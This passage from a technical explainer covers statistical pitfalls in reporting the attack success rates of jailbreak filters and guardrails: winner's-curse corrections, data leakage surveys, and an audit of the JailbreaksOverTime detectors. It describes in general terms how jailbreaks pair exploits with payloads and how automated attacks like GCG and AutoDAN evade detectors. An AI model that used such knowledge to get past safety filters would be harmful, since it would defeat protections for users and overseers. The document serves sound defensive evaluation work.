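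Its simpler version goes through the candidates from worst to best. It first calculates the half-width of the Bonferroni interval for all of them. If the worst candidate is more than four half-widths behind the winner, the method drops it, subtracts a small amount from the permitted failure rate to pay for the risk in doing so, and recalculates the half-width for those that remain. It stops at the first candidate that is close enough to keep. (Four half-widths is the condition for the side of the interval that guards against the winner's curse. For the other side, two are enough.)

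The zoom correction changes nothing in the running example. With a standard error of 4 points, the Bonferroni half-width is about 12 points, so the method drops a setting only if its ASR is about 48 points above the winner's, or roughly 60%. Settings with a true ASR of 20% will almost never score that high on 100 prompts. The correction helps most when the winner is far ahead of every other setting, because the half-width then shrinks towards the ordinary 8 points.

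Zrnic and Fithian also give a more exact version, which can use the correlation between candidates if the team knows it.

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 95% in this kind of guarantee is only an average over all the settings that might have won. The interval could be right 99% of the time when setting 3 wins and 80% of the time when setting 7 wins, as long as the average is at least 95%. That is enough for a claim about "whichever setting our comparison picks", but a claim about setting 7 in particular needs the interval to be right at least 95% of the time when setting 7 wins. In the paper's example with normally distributed data, the zoom correction fell short of this stricter standard. Splitting the data met it but picked worse candidates, because only half the data was used to choose. A score on fresh prompts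 meets it and leaves all the original data available for choosing.

Another way to narrow the interval is to make the choice slightly random, so that it depends less on the luck in the scores. Zrnic and Jordan add random noise to each score before picking the highest. In the running example, their formula (with η = 1 and δ = 0.5) requires noise with a scale of about 26 points to reduce the half-width from 12.1 to 10.4 points, so the team would be picking a setting practically at random. Bakshi and colleagues instead draw the winner with probabilities that strongly favour the top scores, and let the user limit how much selection quality to give up. In their example, this method picked candidates almost as good as the top scorers, with shorter intervals than the zoom correction.

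### Testing several finalists

The usual advice is to run only one model on the final test. Rink and Brannath argue that with little data it can be better to test several, pick the best on the evaluation set, and correct the result for that selection.

In their method, the developer uses the training and validation data to preselect some promising models, then runs all of them on the evaluation set. A computer draws thousands of resamples from that set, each the same size as the original and drawn with replacement, and scores every model on each. It converts each score to a percentile among that model's own resampled scores, so that different models can be compared, and records the highest percentile in each resample. These maxima show how lucky the luckiest model tends to be. If the models nearly always succeed and fail on the same examples, the luckiest is hardly luckier than the others,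 and the correction is small.

The second part, called *bootstrap tilting*, turns this into a bound. It gives more and more weight to the items that the chosen model got wrong, which lowers the model's weighted score, until the model's actual score would be only just plausible if the weighted score were its true score. That weighted score is the lower bound. For a filter, the developer applies the method to the share of attacks blocked, so a lower bound of 80% on that share is an upper bound of 20% on the ASR.

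Rink and Brannath ran 5,000 simulations for each of many combinations of sample size, data type and selection rule. In most combinations, their bounds were correct at least as often as their stated confidence level, and how often they were correct varied less than with the competing methods. Using several finalists instead of one also gave slightly better final models, especially in small samples.

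The method was also tried on breast tumour data, with 175 cases for evaluation. Six preselected models each classified 96.0% of the cases correctly. The new lower bound for the best model was 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for a Clopper–Pearson bound with the Šidák correction, which is similar to the Bonferroni correction. With only one preselected model and no correction, bootstrap tilting gave 92.9%, so testing six near-identical models instead of one lowered the bound by only 0.1 percentage points.

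The team in the running example could use this method if it collected 100 new prompts and could not decide between, say, three settings. The method doesn't make the 12% valid, because that figure was measured on the same set used for tuning. The team could, however, treat all 20 settings as finalists on the 100 new prompts if it had listed them in advance.

### RULER: correcting the score itself

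The methods so far keep the 12% unchanged and widen its bound. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the winner's curse from the data and subtract it. Their report for leaderboards, RULER, mainly uses the *m-out-of-N bootstrap*.

The method treats the N items on hand as the whole population, so each candidate's "true" score is its score on all N items. A computer can then repeatedly draw samples from these items, pick the candidate that scores highest on each sample, and measure how much that score exceeds the candidate's "true" score.

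1. Draw m items at random from the N, with replacement, where m is smaller than N.
2. Score every candidate on those m items and find the winner, w.
3. Subtract w's score on all N items from its score on the m items.
4. Repeat B times, average the differences, and multiply by √(m/N).

As a formula, the correction for first place is

b = √(m/N) × (1/B) × Σ [ score of w_i in resample i − score of w_i on all N items ]

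where the sum runs over the B resamples and w_i is the winner of resample i. The corrected score is the published score minus b. The same calculation for second place, third place and so on corrects the rest of the leaderboard.

Scores on m items are noisier than scores on N, so the smaller resamples exaggerate the winner's curse, and the factor √(m/N) corrects for this. An ordinary bootstrap would use m = N. But two equally good candidates will usually have slightly different scores on the N items by luck, and the ordinary bootstrap would treat this gap as a real difference. In smaller resamples the noise is much larger than such gaps, so either candidate may win. Xu and colleagues normally set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which is 63 for 100 items.

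#### What the method assumes

RULER assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest, that the list of candidates is fixed, and that scores have an upper and lower limit. Candidates' scores on the same item may be correlated in any way. Rewordings of one request are not independent items, so a team that uses them should at least resample whole requests.

The proof that the correction removes the main part of the error needs a stronger assumption, that the candidates fall into groups of exactly equal quality with clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealisation and rely on tests to show that the method works without it. They warn that when real differences are about as large as the noise, some error may remain or the correction may go too far. In one simulation with two models 10 points apart, the better model nearly always won and the true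 winner's curse was below 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points.

#### The sign for a defender

A defender wants a low ASR, so the winner of each resample is the setting with the lowest rate, and its rate is usually lower in the resample than on all 100 prompts. Suppose one resample's winner lets through 5 of 63 attacks, or 7.9%, and lets through 15% of the full 100. The difference is −7.1 points. If the average over all the resamples is −6.5 points, then

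b = √(63/100) × (−6.5) = −5.2 points

and the corrected ASR is 12 − (−5.2) = 17.2%. Subtracting a negative number raises the ASR, as it should. A team that is unsure of the sign can work with the share of attacks blocked, correct 88% down to 82.8%, and convert back. On a leaderboard of attacks, where the highest ASR wins, the formula applies without any change.

The default resample size would remove about three quarters of the 7.5-point error on average, according to the normal approximation, if the 20 settings were equally good and their errors independent. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. When all the models were equally good, smaller resamples worked better. With 100 such models, the default's typical error was about 1.5 times that of the best resample size. When the models differed in quality, the default was within 8% of the best.

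#### Results on leaderboards

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. In a February 2026 copy of its leaderboard, two of the 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%. RULER lowers both scores to 78.3%. This correction of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

The same resamples show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of them, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. RULER puts 13 entries in a top group that the data can't clearly separate.

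Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a test of 81 models on 50 items, which is about the size of many jailbreak evaluations.

To check the corrections, Xu and colleagues randomly divided each benchmark's items in half, ranked the models on one half, and scored them on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. The winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks before correction, and by 0.73 points after. These errors are larger than on the full leaderboards because each half has only half the items. A separate simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified used known true scores, and there the average error fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

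The correction reduces the average error much more than the typical size of the error in a single score. In that simulation, the winner's root-mean-square error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. Most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling error, which no correction for selection can remove, so a corrected score still needs an interval.

The 14 benchmarks cover software repair, customer service, instruction following and similar tasks. None measures security, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on attack success rates. A jailbreak leaderboard could supply the data to test this if it kept each entry's result on each request.

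RULER makes no correction if the winning setting blocks all 100 attacks, because that setting then also blocks every attack in every resample and the differences are zero. The published attack success rate stays at 0%, although the ordinary upper bound is 3.0% and the Bonferroni bound for 20 settings is 5.8%. Bootstrap tilting also fails in this case, and Rink and Brannath suggest a Clopper–Pearson bound instead.

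### Adaptive tuning and missing records

So far the team has used a list of 20 settings that it wrote in advance. Suppose it now lowers its ASR to 0% by adding a rule against each of the 12 prompts that got through, as the developer did in the earlier debugging example. A Bonferroni bound for 21 settings is 5.9%, but the true ASR may still be close to 20%.

Because the team reused the data adaptively, counting only the settings it actually tried is not enough. The zoom correction has the same problem. RULER makes no correction here, as with any result of 0%. Nested cross-validation also fails, because each portion it holds out contains prompts for which the team wrote a rule.

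Missing records cause a milder version of the same problem. If the team tried 20 settings but has records of only five, its Bonferroni bound for 12 successes will be 21.6% instead of 23.7%. In the running example, bounds calculated that way would fail about 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

| Method | If results on the scored prompts shaped the candidates | If the team kept no record of the losers |
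|---|---|---|
| One score on unused prompts | Cannot arise | Valid |
| Split fixed before tuning | Cannot arise if nobody looked at the scoring half | Valid |
| Nested cross-validation on the tuning prompts | Fails | Fails |
| Bonferroni | Fails | Valid if the team knows how many there were |
| Zoom correction | Fails | Fails, because it needs their scores |
| RULER | Fails | Fails, because it needs their result on every item |
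| Rink and Brannath | Fails | Valid if the losers dropped out before the evaluation set |
| SIREN | Fails | Valid if the losers dropped out before the shortlist |

A team can use Rink and Brannath's method or SIREN after any amount of adaptive tuning, but it needs a fresh set that the tuning did not use. Xu and colleagues likewise list adaptive submissions and selective reporting among the biases that their correction does not cover.

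A public leaderboard usually has both problems. Its organisers know how many entries they received but not how many versions each team tried privately, so a correction based on the entries alone tends to be too small. Organisers can at least reduce the adaptive part of the problem by hiding the scores during the contest or limiting them with a method such as the Ladder.

### Publishing the whole candidate pool

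If the team can't get new prompts and has tuned adaptively, it should call the 12% a validation result and publish the data it has. The most useful record is a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each setting, and a yes or no in each cell for whether the attack succeeded. For 100 prompts and 20 settings, the table has 2,000 entries.

This table shows whether the winner stood out or was one of many near-ties, and how often the settings failed on the same prompts. If the settings came from a fixed list, the reader can also use the table to run any of the corrections above. The average ASR over the 20 settings is also useful because selection among them did not affect it. In the running example, the average would be close to 20%, which would give a reader good reason to doubt the 12%.

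The team can identify the prompts by number instead of releasing their text. The numbers are enough for all these calculations, and the text stays private for later use. The team should say which prompts are rewordings of the same request, since a reader would otherwise treat them as independent.

Publishing only the scores of the 20 settings, without the table, is a fair second choice. The scores are enough for a Bonferroni bound and the simpler version of the zoom correction, but not for RULER or Rink and Brannath's method, which need the result on every prompt.

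### A reporting template

A short table can give readers everything they need to judge a selected score. The right-hand column shows how the team might fill it in after testing its frozen setting on 400 new prompts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ASR of one filter setting on new prompts from the same source |
| Pool size | 20 settings, all listed before the first score, none left out |
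| Selection rule | The lowest ASR on the validation prompts |
| Data used to choose | 100 prompts, each based on a different request |
| Data used for the final score | 400 prompts collected later, none a rewording of the first 100 |
| Kept the same in both | Attack (up to 50 rewordings per prompt), target model and judge |
| Number of looks | 20 scores on the validation prompts, 1 on the test prompts |
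| Validation score | 12 of 100 (12%); upper bound for the best of 20 settings, 23.7% |
| Test score | 80 of 400 (20%); upper bound, 23.6% |

The pool size should count everything the team compared on those prompts, including checkpoints, random seeds and versions it abandoned early. A *look* is any time somebody computed a score on the set or read individual results from it. If the team read the prompts that got through and changed the filter in response, the entry should say so, because that invalidates the bound in the validation row.

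The report should include both scores. The gap between them, 8 points here, is a rough estimate of how much selection inflated the winner's score. The estimate is uncertain because the scores have standard errors of about 4 and 2 points.

In an abstract or a results section, one sentence has to do the same job. For a validation result, the team could write:

"We compared 20 filter settings on the same 100 prompts and report the best one, which let through 12 attacks (12%). This is a validation result, with a 95% upper bound of 24% after correcting for the 20 settings."

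For a test result:

"We chose one of 20 filter settings using 100 validation prompts, where the attack success rate against it was 12%. We then tested that setting once, without changing it, on 400 unused prompts, where the rate was 20% (95% upper bound 24%)."

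## Checking whether a published robustness claim rests on unused data

Readers usually see a robustness score after tuning is over, so they have to work out from the paper, and from the code if it is public, which data influenced the score.

### How common the problem is

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over ten years. The papers applied machine learning to problems such as malware detection and network intrusion. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, two of which concern unused data.

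*Data snooping* means training a model with data that would not be available in practice. Researchers do this when they experiment on the test set before the final evaluation, when they ignore dates and train a model on data newer than its test data, or when they clean the data using information they wouldn't have in real use. *Biased parameter selection* is a special case in which the final settings depend on the test set, for example when someone uses it to choose a detection threshold.

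The reviewers found at least some data snooping in 73% of the 30 papers. Each of the ten mistakes, including biased parameter selection, affected at least 17% of them. Some papers gave too little detail about tuning for the reviewers to judge whether the parameter selection was biased. The papers openly discussed only 22% of the mistakes they contained. The reviewers picked the papers as representative examples, not at random, and the research predates the spread of large language models.

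Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, repeated this kind of review for language models. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and kept all 72 papers whose method depended on a language model. Fifteen researchers then checked the papers for nine pitfalls. One was *data leakage*, where the model learns from information it would not have in practice, possibly including the test data.

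| Data leakage | Papers | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Present throughout | 15 | 20.8% |
| Present in part | 5 | 6.9% |
| Likely, without direct evidence | 27 | 37.5% |

Together these make 47 papers, or about 65%, though a later part of the paper gives the share with leakage as 57%. More than half of the 47 are in the "likely" group, typically because the test data were on the internet before the model's training ended. The reviewers also agreed less about leakage than about most other pitfalls, with an agreement score of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The safest conclusion is that leakage definitely affected about a quarter of the papers and may have affected many more.

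The papers discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls that the reviewers rated as at least likely. For data leakage, the share was 21%, or 10 of 47 papers. A paper that doesn't mention leakage may therefore still have it.

Neither survey shows how often researchers now tune a defence on its test prompts. Evertz and colleagues did not include biased parameter selection among their nine pitfalls. The two surveys are also not fully independent, because three researchers worked on both.

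### Three reasons for a lower score on new data

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the attacks in an old benchmark but only 60% of those in a new collection. The developers may have selected the filter because it did well on the old benchmark. The filter, or the language model inside it, may have been trained on the old benchmark. Or the new attacks may be of a different kind, so that even a filter with no connection to the old benchmark would block fewer of them.

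If selection or training caused the fall, the 95% was too high even for the old kind of attack. If the kind of attack changed, the 95% may be correct, but it doesn't apply to the new collection.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs new prompts of the same kind as the old ones and a second version of the filter trained with the same settings but without the old prompts. The numbers in this table are invented.

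| Attacks blocked | Old benchmark | New prompts, same kind | New prompts, different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter as published | 95% | 88% | 60% |
| Retrained without the old prompts | 90% | 88% | 60% |

The change in kind accounts for the 28 points between 88% and 60%. Training on the old prompts accounts for 5 points, because removing them lowered the score on the old benchmark from 95% to 90% and did not change the other scores. The remaining 2 points could come from selection, since the settings still suit the old benchmark, or from chance, since with 400 prompts in each set the difference has a standard error of about 2 points.

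Outsiders often cannot retrain a model. For data that span a model's training cut-off (the date its training data ends), Evertz and colleagues suggest comparing its scores on items from before and after that date. Because the later items may be harder, it also helps to test an older model whose training ended before any of the items appeared. If the older model does equally well on both groups and the newer one does worse on the later items, training on the earlier items is a likely reason.

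#### Measuring the effect of training on test data

Evertz and colleagues measured how much a model's score rises when its training data includes part of the test set. They trained a small code model to recognise vulnerable functions, using three public datasets, and then trained further copies with part of the test set added. They compared the models by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged functions that are truly vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it almost in proportion.

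Simple memorisation would have an effect of about this size. If a model gets half the test items right unaided and then memorises a fifth of the test set, its accuracy rises by 0.2 × 50 = 10 points.

They also checked whether seven well-known language models had memorised PrimeVul, one of the three datasets. They gave each model the first half of 100 functions and of 100 developers' notes and asked it to complete them. No model completed a single one, even approximately. The code came from prominent public projects, so a reviewer could reasonably have marked leakage as "likely" here. Evertz and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely. (A model can learn something from a text without being able to recite it, so the test is not proof.)

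#### Two comparisons that mix the causes

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails, models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones.

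Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts but says that the gap can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Many present a harmful request as ordinary business or research, and in one the user poses as a vendor and asks how to access a company's vendor database. A guardrail built to catch requests for malware might miss that request even if it had never been trained on a benchmark.

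Harmless prompts also make up about 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. This difference can lower the accuracy of a guardrail that rarely flags anything, such as LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young's totals imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its 26-point fall may come entirely from the smaller share of harmless prompts. By the same calculation, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard caught still fell substantially, from about 90% to roughly a third.

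*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but a change in the kind of data could explain the zero without it. Protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours are plain requests with no attack added. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught none of the plain harmful requests and 8% of the indirect injections.

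*GuardNet* ranks its detectors by the highest F1 that any detection threshold gives on the 200 prompts. Each threshold is therefore chosen using those prompts, which makes them development data for that ranking. Half of the prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged all 200 would have an F1 of 0.67.

### Splitting by source, attack type and date

A random split puts prompts from the same source in both training and test data. Fomin measured how much this can raise a detector's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. The detector is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, and the data are 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts.

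The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test portions, and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time and trained on the others, and the AUC on the held-out datasets fell to 0.912. Across detectors built on four language models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy when training left it out |
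|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

(The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.)

The official test prompts were not used in training, but scores on them still greatly overestimated performance on prompts from a new source. One possible reason is that most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A detector can do well on them by learning that anything formatted like a business email from the Enron collection is harmless. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

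Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing the 14 clearest ones from a related detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, and a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) also takes its training and test data from different sources. It uses 18 datasets to train detectors, with 20% of the training data set aside for validation, and reserves nine other datasets for testing. This separation applies only to detectors trained in the study, because the developers of a downloaded detector may have used any of the 27 datasets.

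A researcher who leaves out one source at a time can still pick a new threshold for each one, which nobody could do in practice. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter evaluation, called Gate AI, that leaves out one dataset at a time but uses the same threshold for all of them.

#### Jailbreaks from later months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) split their data by date. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month's data, and ran it unchanged on data from the following months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

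The dates are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of a website where users voted for jailbreaks that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten at random, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. The speed of the decline therefore depends partly on their assumptions about how people choose a jailbreak.

They also tested two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from the dataset. People had written the dataset's jailbreaks. A version of the detector that retrains every week caught more than 99% of those jailbreaks, but only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

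The unchanged detector lost about 5 points over nine months, while even the retrained one lost more than 80 against a new type of attack. "Tested on later data" is therefore a very different claim from "tested on new attacks".

### Near-duplicates across a split

Two prompts are *near-duplicates* if they differ in wording but test almost the same thing. Each jailbreak prompt that Piet and colleagues collected has an *exploit*, such as a story about a chatbot without rules, followed by a *payload*, the harmful request. The 3,000 prompts from the voting website share only 76 exploits, about 39 prompts per exploit, but each has a different payload.

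A program that removes exact duplicates would keep all 3,000. A random split would then put nearly every exploit on both sides. The test score would measure how well the detector recognises familiar exploits with new payloads, which is much easier than recognising a new exploit.

To test on new exploits, the researcher should keep all the prompts for each exploit in the same split, as with the rewordings in AdvBench. If payloads also repeat across prompts, the researcher has to separate both exploits and payloads, which uses up data quickly. If every exploit is paired with every payload, holding out 20% of each leaves 64% of the combinations for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% combine a held-out exploit or payload with one used in training, so the researcher has to discard them or report them separately.

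Splitting by date solves only part of the problem, because old exploits stay in use. Suppose 40% of the jailbreaks in the last month use exploits from the training month, and the detector catches all of them. If its overall miss rate is 5.5%, it misses 9.2% of the jailbreaks that use new exploits.

Public datasets also contain prompts copied from one another. Piet and colleagues removed 50 prompts from one source because they had come from another. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* removes duplicates both within and between its datasets. A reader with access to the data can search for other duplicates by deleting the payloads and comparing the remaining text, or by using a language model to measure similarity of meaning. Either way, it helps to read the closest pairs, because no similarity score separates rewordings from merely related prompts without error.

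### An audit in six steps

The following order puts the questions that a reader can answer from the text alone near the beginning.

1. *Find every choice.* These include the checkpoint, settings, prompts, threshold, judge and attack, as well as which items the researchers removed from the data. In the text, look for phrases such as "we found that" and "worked best". In the code, an oddly precise default, such as a threshold of 0.37, often comes from a search.
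2. *Find the data behind each choice.* If the text says only "in our experiments", see which file the code loads when it makes the comparison. Until something shows otherwise, assume that the reported set influenced the choice.
3. *Count the candidates.* Multiply the options that the researchers combined, so five layers, two positions and three thresholds make 30. The rows in the paper's tables give a minimum, since failed versions may be missing. If the developers read individual failures and changed the defence in response, no count is high enough.
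4. *Check how much tuning the baselines received.* They should get the same number of tries, the same rule for picking a checkpoint or threshold, and the same access to training data from the tested sources.
5. *Check the judges and target models.* A judge that scores the result should not also have guided the attack or labelled the data, and a target model should not have helped to build the attack, as one did in the MLCommons jailbreak test.
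6. *Estimate the possible error.* For equally good candidates with independent errors, multiply the standard error of one score by 1.5 for 10 candidates, 1.9 for 20 or 2.5 for 100. Base the standard error on the number of independent cases, such as exploits, not on the number of prompts. If the claimed gain is much larger than the result, selection alone can't explain it. If it isn't, the paper needs a correction or a new test.

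Fomin's study shows why the last step matters. To compare four language models, Fomin chose the layer and position to read from by accuracy on the left-out datasets, which made those datasets development data. But on one model, the best layer was only half a point more accurate than the default. Choosing this way also tends to raise the scores on left-out data, so if anything it makes the gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points look slightly too small.

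### The audit applied to JailbreaksOverTime

*JailbreaksOverTime* suits this check because it proposes two defences, has public code and data, and describes many of its choices. One defence, the *continuous detector*, is a small language model that classifies prompts and retrains every week on its own earlier classifications. The other, *Active Monitoring*, looks for prompts that received a harmful response. It replaces the payload in each prompt with ten other harmful requests in turn, and flags the prompt if the new responses cover at least five types of harm.

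At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the continuous detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the same detector without retraining. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts.

#### Choices, data and candidates

| Choice | Candidates | Data behind it, according to the main text |
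|---|---|---|
| Classifier that marks responses as harmful | 6 | "Our tests" |
| The ten replacement payloads | "Many" | Well-known jailbreaks, tried on the models Mistral and Vicuna |
| Five types of harm as the threshold | At most 10 | "Our experiments" |
| Examples that show how to find the payload | Not stated | Jailbreaks from outside the dataset |
| Retraining schedule, amount of data and model | 10 versions in the tables | The dataset itself |

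Only the examples used to find the payload clearly come from outside the dataset. The paper plots error rates for Active Monitoring at different thresholds and gives a false-positive rate below 1% "in our experiments" as the reason for choosing a threshold of five. Unless the code shows that this plot used other prompts, readers should treat the 1% as a development score.

The continuous detector also needs a threshold, and the value that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1% depends on the harmless prompts in the evaluation. The main text describes no separate set for finding it. Setting the threshold on the evaluation prompts is a common way to compare detectors, and it treats the retrained and fixed versions alike. Someone deploying the detector would have to choose the threshold in advance and might get a different false-positive rate.

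#### Baselines

The fixed detector is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of retraining, because it uses the same model and first month of data as the continuous detector. The paper also compares the continuous detector with PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks and the continuous detector missed 0.2%. But the continuous detector had trained on a month of prompts from the same sources as the test prompts, while Piet and colleagues used PromptGuard without training it on those sources. The fixed detector missed 2.0%, so most of the advantage over PromptGuard doesn't come from retraining.

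#### Judges and target models

Active Monitoring uses the same model and moderation tool that Piet and colleagues used to help label the dataset. To find jailbreaks among the harmless prompts, they ran the prompts through Mistral and used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag harmful responses. They then read the 1,200 prompts that produced the flagged responses and found 54 jailbreaks. Active Monitoring also ignores any prompt whose response the tool doesn't flag.

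If a hidden jailbreak produced no flagged response, it stayed in the dataset labeled harmless. Active Monitoring would then get credit for ignoring it, while the continuous detector would get a false positive for catching it. Readers can't tell from the paper how many such prompts there are. To estimate the number, someone would have to read a random sample of the prompts whose responses weren't flagged.

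The tool also determines which jailbreaks count as producing a harmful response. The 95.9% therefore leaves out every jailbreak the tool missed, and the 81.5% is the better figure for the whole system.

#### The possible error

Picking the best of the ten versions in the tables can explain very little of the 3.9-point gain from retraining. If the versions were equally good and the dataset had 3,500 independent jailbreaks, picking the best would overstate a detection rate of 99.7% by about 0.1 points.

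However, the jailbreaks are not independent. An average exploit from the voting website accounts for about 1% of all the jailbreaks, so a detector that missed one more exploit completely would score about one point lower. The 3.9-point gain from retraining is equivalent to about four such exploits. The fixed detector's rate also had a margin of error of 2 points over ten repetitions with different seeds. Retraining probably helps, but 3.9 points is a rough estimate of how much.

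How the thresholds were chosen makes little difference to the false-positive rates expected on new prompts of the same kind. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on 19,650 harmless prompts is about 20 mistakes, with a standard error of 4 or 5, so the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.15%. For Active Monitoring's 1% rate, choosing among ten thresholds would add about 0.1 percentage points even if all ten had the same true rate.

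The results differ far more on new types of attack. Active Monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, compared with 95.9% of the successful jailbreaks in the dataset. Piet and colleagues attribute the misses to the step that separates the payload from the rest of the prompt, which often fails when part of the prompt is nonsense. Fresh prompts from the same websites would not have revealed this weakness.
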